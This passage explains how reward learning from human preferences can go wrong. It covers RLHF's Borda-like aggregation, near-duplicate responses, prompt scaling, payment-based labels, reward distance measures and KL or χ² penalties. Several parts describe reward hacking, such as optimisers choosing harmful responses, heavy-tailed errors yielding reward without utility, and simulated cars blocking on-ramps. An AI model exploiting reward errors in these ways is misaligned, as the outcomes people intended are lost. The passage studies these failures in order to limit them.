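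RLHF lacks this protection because its scores depend on which responses the judges happened to compare. Suppose λ = 10 and there are three responses, A, B and C. Nearly everyone has utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, while the other 0.02 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. If almost all comparisons involve C, B scores higher than A, because B's few supporters give it slightly more votes against C than A gets. If the starting model also almost never produces C, and the KL limit keeps C rare, RLHF must choose between A and B. It picks B, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high. This example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

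The guarantee for Nash learning is also limited. In the grant example, Nash learning would leave the grant out, as RLHF does, because 58 per cent of choices favour the reply without it. Moving the zero of the utility scale also changes distortion, but not decisions. Average utilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give a ratio of 2, but adding 1 to everyone's utilities reduces the ratio to 1.17, while the loss stays at 0.2. Distortion can also occur without disagreement between people. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) finds it with a single judge when one model has to answer many queries.

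A chatbot can give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that take a user's group memberships as input. With enough data, the method keeps distortion at or below D in every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1. A chatbot with data on which students had low incomes could mention the grant only to them.

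Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They treated equal ratings from different people as equal utilities. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If a person's group gives no information about their preferences, no method can improve on D in the worst case.

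### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score is an average over the responses in the data, so adding a response can reverse the order of two others. The table uses the earlier example, in which 60 per cent of judges rank the responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Responses in the data | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 45% | A |
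| A, B and C | 57% | 63% | B |
| A, B, three paraphrases of B, and C | 58% | 57% | A |

The paraphrases add no new content, and judges are indifferent between them and B. Adding them still puts A ahead, because A now meets more opponents that it beats 60 per cent of the time. This problem differs from sensitivity to rewording, because it arises even if the reward model scores all versions of B alike. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common because language models tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers.

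Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate of an existing response can substantially change the rewards learned by the standard fit, however similar the two responses are. They propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights. The four versions of B would together have roughly the weight that B had alone, so B would return to the top. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates if similar responses have similar utilities for every judge.

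Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test using descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the standard fit's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted fit's average scores for the topics barely moved. The researchers built this case to demonstrate the problem, so it does not show how often near-duplicates distort rewards in practice.

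The remedy requires a measure of distance between responses, and a poor measure could count a safe answer and a dangerous one as duplicates because they differ by a single word. The weighted fit still ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, so it does not correct for differences in stakes. Exact copies do not affect the result of Nash learning without a KL limit, but Halpern and colleagues note that even very close paraphrases can change it.

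## Why do trade-offs between prompts come out wrong?

Trade-offs can also go wrong with a single judge, because one language model has to answer many prompts. A change that improves some answers may make others worse, and the developer has to decide which set of answers is better overall.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error in the answer to the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style in its answers to the other two, worth 0.2 per prompt. B gives the better answer to two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

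Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in practice by following 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons had a higher loss than at the start. Mislabelled pairs can also cause a rise in loss, so some of these cases may not be real trade-offs.

### What preferences between models determine

Whitfill and Slocum apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to preferences between whole language models. Mixing two models means averaging their response probabilities on every prompt. If a developer's preferences meet the axioms, there is a reward function r such that the developer prefers whichever model π has the higher value of

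sum over all prompts x and responses y of π(y|x) · r(x, y).

The proof uses an existing theorem about state-dependent utility, with prompts in place of states. The sum has no separate weight for how often users send each prompt, so the reward r must include that frequency. A rare prompt with high stakes can therefore have the same reward gap as a common prompt with low stakes.

Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences between models exactly when

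r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a positive.

The shift b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the scale a must be the same for all of them. The proof has three steps:

1. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two sums for a given model. If they rank all models in the same order, then U₁ = f(U₂) for some increasing function f.
2. Both sums are linear in the response probabilities, so the value of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their values. The function f must preserve such mixtures, which makes it a straight line: U₁ = a · U₂ + c.
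3. Now change a model's response to one prompt from y to y′ and leave everything else the same. Since U₁ − a · U₂ stays at c, r₁ − a · r₂ must be the same for y and y′. It can therefore depend only on the prompt, and b(x) is its value.

The table applies several changes to the medical example. Each entry is A's reward minus B's.

| Reward function | Medical prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Total |
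|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| 50 added to all rewards on the medical prompt | 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| All rewards doubled | 200 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 199.2 |
| Rewards on the medical prompt divided by 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The last change reverses the choice between the models, even though the judge's preferences on each prompt stay the same, including preferences between lotteries over responses. A prompt-dependent scale therefore doesn't affect choices within a prompt, but it can change choices between models.

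### Why rankings within prompts are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no learning method can always find the best available model from data that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to prompt 1 and the second model gives the better answer to prompt 2.
2. One possible judge cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. They agree about which response to each prompt is better.
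3. Both judges produce the same data, so the learning method chooses the same model for both. That model is wrong for one of them.

The result covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that uses only such data, however much of it there is. The two judges in the proof also agree on every lottery over responses to the same prompt, so asking about these lotteries would not help, although the answers would reveal every ratio of utility differences within each prompt. With n prompts, the data would still not determine n − 1 numbers, which are the scales of the other prompts relative to the first.

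The theorem shows that no method always succeeds. But if one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt, rankings are enough to find it.

### Can noise supply a common scale?

The proof assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same precision λ on every prompt, the noise gives rewards a common unit across prompts. Unlimited comparisons then determine the reward up to one common scale and a shift for each prompt. Preferences between models determine the reward up to the same scale and shifts, so comparisons are sufficient under this assumption.

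Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice rates measure importance. An answer without an obvious spelling mistake may win nearly every comparison against one that has it, and so may an answer without dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice matters much more.

Suppose the precision λ really is 1 on the medical prompt. With a gap of 100, the better answer will win all of 1,000 comparisons. But a gap of 7 would produce the same record about 40 per cent of the time, so 1,000 comparisons are hardly enough to distinguish the two. A spelling gap of 0.2 should give a choice rate of only 55 per cent at λ = 1. If people pick the correctly spelt answer 99 per cent of the time, their precision on that prompt is about 23, and a learner that assumes λ = 1 infers a gap of 4.6. Two such gaps add up to 9.2, so if the learner estimates the medical gap at 7, it chooses the wrong model.

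Differences that are hard to see, as in the earlier medicine dose example, cause the opposite error. A learner that ignores the extra noise gives that prompt too little weight.

Khorasani and colleagues try to estimate a scale for each prompt. A single pair of responses cannot determine a scale, so they train a small network to predict it from features of the prompt. The network uses labels of how strongly people preferred one response, and its output always lies between ½ and 2. A reward model rated the resulting language model's answers above those of a version with a constant scale in 57.7 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. However, Khorasani and colleagues say that the estimated scale may also reflect errors in the models used to fit it. A factor of 2 either way would also be much too small for the medical example.

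### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people directly how much an improvement matters. Economists often measure this by willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to get the better option. The labellers ranked two responses and then stated the most they would happily spend to get the better one. Some instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

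Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a data set from Anthropic. They reported that adding an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing. One randomly chosen example with a high value, 6.34, compares a full answer about data structures with a response that contains only a spreadsheet error message. An example with a low value, 0.13, compares two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

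For a payment w to move from response y to response y′, training minimises the average of

[r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w]².

The same idea gives a version of DPO, called CDPO, in which the difference between the policy's implicit rewards must match w. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising a reward learned this way always selects the best available model if the payments cover every pair of responses and equal the true differences in utility.

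The second condition requires money to have the same value whichever response the person gets. That is plausible for small sums, but what someone can pay to avoid a dangerous medical error also depends on how much money they have. The payments were also hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are usually fairly similar. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, only the common scale would change, which is harmless, but the trade-offs would change if they exaggerated only on prompts that sound serious.

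Combining labellers can also distort trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, and only one labeller judges each training example. This is reasonable if all labellers see a similar mix of prompts. But if one of them judged mostly medical questions, the division would shrink the stakes on those prompts. On a separate test set, the labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

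Replacing the labellers with a language model may not solve these problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single set of dollar values explains both the prices that language models put on single items and their money judgments about pairs of offers.

### Do the payments improve training?

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the payments contain information that ordinary comparisons miss. On held-out data, CDPO's implicit reward gaps predicted payments with 56 per cent less squared error than DPO's. CDPO had an advantage here because it trains on payments with the same error measure. They also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model assumes that the noise in judgments of one pair is logistic, not that gaps follow a logistic distribution across pairs.

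The first experiment tested the theory most directly. It used two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could compare the models as a whole. The labellers gave choices and payments for each prompt, then said which model they preferred. DPO and CDPO each used the data from individual prompts to set the weight on each model.

In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the right model 90.3 per cent of the time and DPO 83.3 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. In 12 of these the labeller was indifferent, so either choice counted as right. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4.

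This is good evidence that payments contain information about trade-offs. But someone who has just priced three improvements may simply add up the prices when comparing the models. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after promising results, which may have made the difference look larger than it is.

The second experiment used an existing reward model as the true utility function. CDPO learned from the exact reward gaps and DPO only from their signs. Both methods trained a 2023 Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. CDPO reached a 50 per cent higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. The experiment shows how useful the sizes of the gaps are when they contain no errors, but it did not test whether people can provide them.

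The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the real payments. The figures in every row but the last show how often the trained model's implicit reward ranked two responses in the same order as the labeller did.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
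| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on important comparisons and worse on style, as the theory predicts. However, both methods were close to guessing on the full set, and both almost always lost to GPT-4. The results depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 per cent of all pairs correctly and DPO 50 per cent, but at β = 0.25 both ranked 34 per cent correctly. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

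### Queries as voters

Zhao and colleagues ask how much a developer can lose by relying on rankings. In their theory, a language model already has a set of strategies before preference training, such as answering directly or checking every step. Training only changes which strategy it uses for each query. The model maps each query to an internal representation and must treat queries with the same representation alike.

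The problem then resembles an election, with queries as voters and strategies as candidates. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three queries that the model cannot tell apart. The table adds numbers that fit their example.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
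| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

RLHF follows the Borda rule and selects A, although C has the highest total utility. C is never the best strategy for any query but is always nearly as good. Other methods based on rankings cannot reliably do better, because the rankings would be the same if C had a utility of 0.1 on each query, and A would then be the right choice.

With more strategies, the possible loss grows. Take a model with 100 strategies that cannot tell any queries apart.

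1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups. Queries in the first group rank strategy 1 first, those in the second group rank strategy 2 first, and so on. They all rank the remaining strategies in the same order.
2. The learning method sees these rankings and gives each strategy a probability. At least one of the first ten strategies must get a probability of 10 per cent or less. Call it s.
3. Suppose that for the group that ranks s first, s has a utility of 1 and all other strategies have almost none. For every other query, each strategy has a utility of about 0.01. Tiny differences between these values are enough to produce the rankings.
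4. The learned policy then has an average utility of at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using s would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much.

For m strategies and √m groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least about √m/2. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio, or distortion, also grows at least in proportion to √m for models that can tell some queries apart, provided the queries far outnumber both the strategies and the internal representations. In their proof, the groups are spread so evenly over the representations that no way of sorting the queries separates the groups well. The result holds even with unlimited data from a judge who never makes a mistake. However, the proof uses utilities chosen to defeat the learning method, so typical losses may be much smaller.

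Zhao and colleagues extend the result to noisy judges, but with a particular kind of noise. If two strategies have utilities u₁ and u₂ on a query, the judge prefers the first with probability

u₁ / (u₁ + u₂).

Only the ratio of the utilities matters in this formula. A judge prefers a utility of 0.9 to one of 0.1 in 90 per cent of comparisons, and 0.009 to 0.001 equally often, although the first difference is a hundred times as large. The noise therefore contains no information about the scale of the utilities on each query, and worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to the number of strategies. The bound for perfect judges is lower because it holds even when the utilities on each query must add up to 1, a restriction that Zhao and colleagues drop here.

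The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with log u as the reward. Multiplying all utilities on one prompt by the same factor adds a constant to these rewards, and that constant cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, so the comparisons can't be used to recover it. The theorem therefore does not contradict the earlier result, which gives a common scale when the logistic noise is in the utilities themselves and has equal precision on every prompt.

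### Why rankings can penalise caution

Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is often a compromise like strategy C. A model that stops to check its work avoids some errors but gives longer, messier answers to questions it would have got right anyway. It often cannot tell in advance which questions need checking. When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked on ten puzzles and mathematics problems, the vast majority of its backtracking was unnecessary.

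Researchers tested how a judge treats backtracking in answers to questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. For each question, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, usually preferred the answer without it.

| Answers compared | Instructions to the judge | MATH, prefers no backtracking | LiveBench, prefers no backtracking |
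|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | As for InstructGPT's labellers | 78% | 52% |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Minimal | 94% | 70% |
| Shortest of each kind | As for InstructGPT's labellers | 72% | 56% |
| Shortest of each kind | Minimal | 78% | 70% |

The judge may have been right, because if both answers are correct, the more direct one may well be better for that query. The experiment left out cases where checking turns a wrong answer into a right one. It therefore shows that a judge may penalise unnecessary caution, but not that this would happen across a full set of comparisons.

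That depends on the numbers. Suppose they match the Pell Grant example, with queries in place of users, so that checking lowers utility by 1 point on 80 per cent of queries and raises it by 10 points on the rest. Checking is better on average, but a perfect judge would prefer the direct answer in 80 per cent of comparisons. As in that example, logistic noise would not fix the problem if the reward model could not distinguish the two kinds of query.

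Training on problems with checkable answers can avoid this. A correct answer gets the same reward on every problem, so the model gets more reward whenever checking its work prevents an error. A later step, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, can still change how much each problem counts.

### When prompts do not compete

If a policy can choose its response to each prompt without affecting its responses to others, it maximizes total reward by choosing the best response to every prompt. The reward model then only needs to rank the responses to each prompt correctly, and its reward scale can differ between prompts without doing harm. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition because it chooses separately for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound also disappears when a model can give every query its own representation.

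A larger network comes closer to this ideal, but it must also answer prompts that no judge has seen. It answers them using what it learned from similar prompts, so improving one kind of answer can still affect another.

A limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model can also make prompts compete. If the limit applies to the average KL divergence over all prompts, moving further on spelling leaves less room to improve medical advice. A penalty with a fixed β removes this competition, but a wrong prompt scale still changes how far the policy moves on each prompt.

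### Selecting responses from a shared pool

Even the shift for each prompt matters when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep only the highest-scoring ones for further training.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the highest-scoring 30 per cent of all responses gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

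The prompt shifts therefore contained useful information, even though three of the models had learned only from pairwise comparisons, which do not determine these shifts. The shifts' usefulness must come from how the networks generalise, and it is not guaranteed. On another data set, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, but about zero per cent of the variation in human ratings.

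Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this information raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. The model trained without it was slightly better at ranking pairs of responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 per cent correct compared with 75.3, so anyone choosing between the two by the usual accuracy test would have picked the model that selected lower-rated responses on average.

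## How wrong can a reward be before decisions suffer?

The size of a reward model's errors can be as poor a predictor of the decisions it leads to as its accuracy on pairs. Suppose a coding agent can submit a patch at once, for a reward of 1, or run the tests first, for no immediate reward. After the tests, it can write a thorough fix, for a reward of 3, or a hasty one, for a reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to run the tests and then write the thorough fix, for a return of 2.7. The table compares the true reward with two learned ones. The plain distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the true and learned values of the four rewards.

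| | Patch at once | Run tests | Thorough fix | Hasty fix | Plain distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward A | 2 | 18 | −14 | −18 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Learned reward B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Reward A is the true reward with potential shaping added, then doubled, so it ranks all policies correctly. Reward B is much closer to the true reward, but optimizing it selects the immediate patch. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this mismatch between distance and decisions has no limit. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it arbitrarily far away without changing any decision. A reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, yet the distance between them can be made as small as one likes by shrinking both.

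### Distances that ignore harmless changes

A more useful distance cancels the harmless changes before it compares anything. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced such a distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps:

1. Remove shaping. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, A and S′ are random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.
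2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen range of transitions, the coverage distribution. A correlation ignores positive scaling.
3. Convert it into a distance between 0 and 1, √((1 − ρ)/2).

For a single choice, shaping only adds a constant, so the correlation is enough to compute the distance. The programmer's utilities (10, 6 and 0) have a correlation of 0.96 with their squares over the three outcomes, which gives a distance of 0.14. Even with a distance this small, using the squares to choose between the patch and a risky rewrite can lose up to 2.4 of the 10 points at stake.

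STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also cancel redistribution of reward over successor states. One version works as follows:

1. Fix any policy, such as choosing at random, and replace each reward by the advantage of its action under that policy, the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s). Here V is the expected return of the fixed policy.
2. Divide all the advantages by the square root of the sum of their squares.
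3. Take half the plain distance between the two resulting lists.

In the coding example, a random choice after the tests earns 2 on average under the true reward, so the thorough fix has an advantage of 1 and the hasty fix has an advantage of −1. Running the tests is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the immediate patch is worth 1. The average of these is 1.4, so running the tests has an advantage of 0.4 and the immediate patch has an advantage of −0.4.

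| | Patch at once | Run tests | Thorough fix | Hasty fix | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learned reward A | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Learned reward B | 0.325 | −0.325 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.995 |

A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are typically about 0.7 apart.

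### What the distances guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that if one follows the best policy for a learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward R, the regret is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the root of the summed squared rewards. K measures coverage. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no such K exists and the bound fails.

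The bound is loose. Regret can never exceed 2‖R‖/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8K). With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 4,096, which would require a distance below 0.00003.

Skalse and colleagues prove a bound for STARC that covers any change of policy, whether or not training finds the best one. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

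true return of π₁ − true return of π₂ ≤ U · (best true return − worst true return) · (STARC distance).

The constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The loss also has a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward puts in this order, it is at least another positive constant times the same product. Any other distance with both properties differs from STARC by at most constant factors. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and the distance applies to one environment and one discount factor. The pair in the lower bound need not include the best policies, so a reward that misjudges only inferior options can have a positive distance without causing regret.

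EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for treating two rewards as different when they differ only by redistribution over successor states, which changes no policy's return. Two rewards that differ only in this way can have an EPIC distance of almost 1. They also object to measuring regret relative to ‖R‖, because step rewards can be large even where the agent's choices make little difference to the return. A loss that is small relative to ‖R‖ may then be nearly the most the agent could have lost.

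Gleave and colleagues made EPIC sensitive to redistribution so that the distance would stay meaningful when the environment changes. They compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If the agent always moves as intended, the rewards have the same best policy. If it can slip, a detour is worthwhile under only one of them, and EPIC puts the rewards 0.27 apart. They note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. EPIC therefore suits a reward that people will reuse in other environments, while STARC suits a reward for a known environment.

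*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposed DARD, a distance between reward functions. EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. DARD uses knowledge of the environment's dynamics to avoid many of these transitions. But it comes without a regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues construct a case in which it assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions.

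Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC, or 0.87 with absolute instead of squared differences. Distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order.

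### A small average error and a large regret

These distances require the true reward, or a good substitute for it. A developer usually has only the average error on a test set, which can be small even when the learned reward makes one disastrous mistake.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A good one has a true reward of 1, a neutral one has 0 and a harmful one has −10. The harmful response makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. The reward model scores the other two correctly but gives the harmful one a 5. Its mean absolute error is only 0.001 × 15 = 0.015, yet an optimiser that maximises the score picks the harmful response, whose true reward is 11 lower than that of the good one.

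The mean error limits regret if every response is common enough in the data. Let ε be the mean error and p the rarest response's share of the data.

1. If the optimiser picks y′ when y is best, the learned score of y′ is at least that of y. The true loss is therefore at most the error on y plus the error on y′.
2. Each of these errors counts towards ε with a weight of at least p, so their sum is at most ε/p.

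In the example the limit is 0.015/0.001 = 15, and the actual loss is 11. If a response is worse than the best one by L and has a data share below ε/L, a learned score that overrates only that response, by slightly more than L, makes the optimiser choose it while the mean error stays below ε. So however small the mean error, some data distributions allow a large regret. With a million possible responses, the rarest has a share of at most one in a million, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires a mean error below 0.000001. Language models have far more possible responses, so the error would have to be smaller still.

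Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this flaw, called Mirage, for a simulated agent that has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows its EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from an agent that moves at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two. The table also includes two rewards learned from artificial feedback.

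| Reward | Random agent | Expert | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Mirage looks nearly perfect on the expert's data because the expert almost never goes near the remote spot. The error shows up only in data from the mixture, which gets past the wall and then strays. Removing differences in shaping and scale does not reveal an error where data is missing.

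*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes the same requirement for learning from limited data. A method that simply maximises a learned reward needs data that cover every policy it might choose, including bad ones, while a suitably cautious method needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

### How far a penalty helps

A KL penalty makes rare responses expensive to choose. Suppose the starting model produces the harmful response 0.1 per cent of the time and the other two equally often. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy then gives these results:

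| KL weight β | Probability of the harmful response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 7% | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 84% | −8.3 |
| 0 | 100% | −10 |

A strong penalty prevents the disaster but also prevents most of the possible improvement. The protection is limited because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Always giving a response that the starting model produces once in a thousand samples results in a KL divergence of 6.9, and for a one-in-a-million response it is 13.8. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a regret bound for KL-penalised training that combines the reward error on the labelled data with a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when the rewards are bounded.

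Best-of-n sampling also limits exposure to reward errors when n is small. It selects the harmful response whenever that response appears among the samples, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time with 4 samples and 12 per cent with 128. The average true reward falls from 0.89 to −0.32. Accordingly, the regret bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error.

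Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest a penalty based on a different measure, the χ² divergence. For one-step tasks it is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under the new policy, minus 1. Always giving the once-in-a-thousand response then costs 999. If r is the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

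with each gain in units of that reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. In the three-response example r is 0.65. Maximising the right-hand side gives a policy that produces the good response 98.7 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1.3 per cent. Its average true reward is 0.86, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.72. No choice of β in the KL penalty gets above 0.54. But setting the χ² penalty this way requires an estimate of r, and a rare disaster is easy to miss when estimating it.

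For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, because small changes in its choices can lead to very different situations. They tested this in simulations where the learned or hand-written reward was known to go wrong. In the traffic task, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could go faster. The figures are true rewards at each method's best penalty strength.

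| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The chatbot task has only one step, so the penalty in its last column applies directly to responses. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. On this task, the difference between the penalties' results is smaller than the variation between runs. Choosing the best strength for each penalty also requires the true reward, which a developer would not have.

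### When errors have heavy tails

The harmful response above has a limited score, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers the case where some errors are enormous. It treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of large values falls exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose a response from the starting model has probability 1/t² of getting a learned reward above t. A new policy could produce responses above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. These responses have an average reward of 2t, so the change raises the overall average by about 20, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. The policy therefore gets its extra reward with almost no KL penalty, and if the high scores are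 pure error, users gain nothing. If the starting probability of exceeding t is e^(−t) instead, raising it to 10/t produces a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high learned reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more utility than that model. Training need not find these policies, and capping the reward rules them out. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility is unbounded. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the three-response example, where the worst response has the large error.

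They also examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search found text with extreme scores, but this text was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. For these models, at least, large gains in reward do not seem to be possible with very little KL divergence.

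### A slightly wrong discount rate or environment

A learned reward can also be wrong because of the assumptions used to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations by assuming how the demonstrator plans. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

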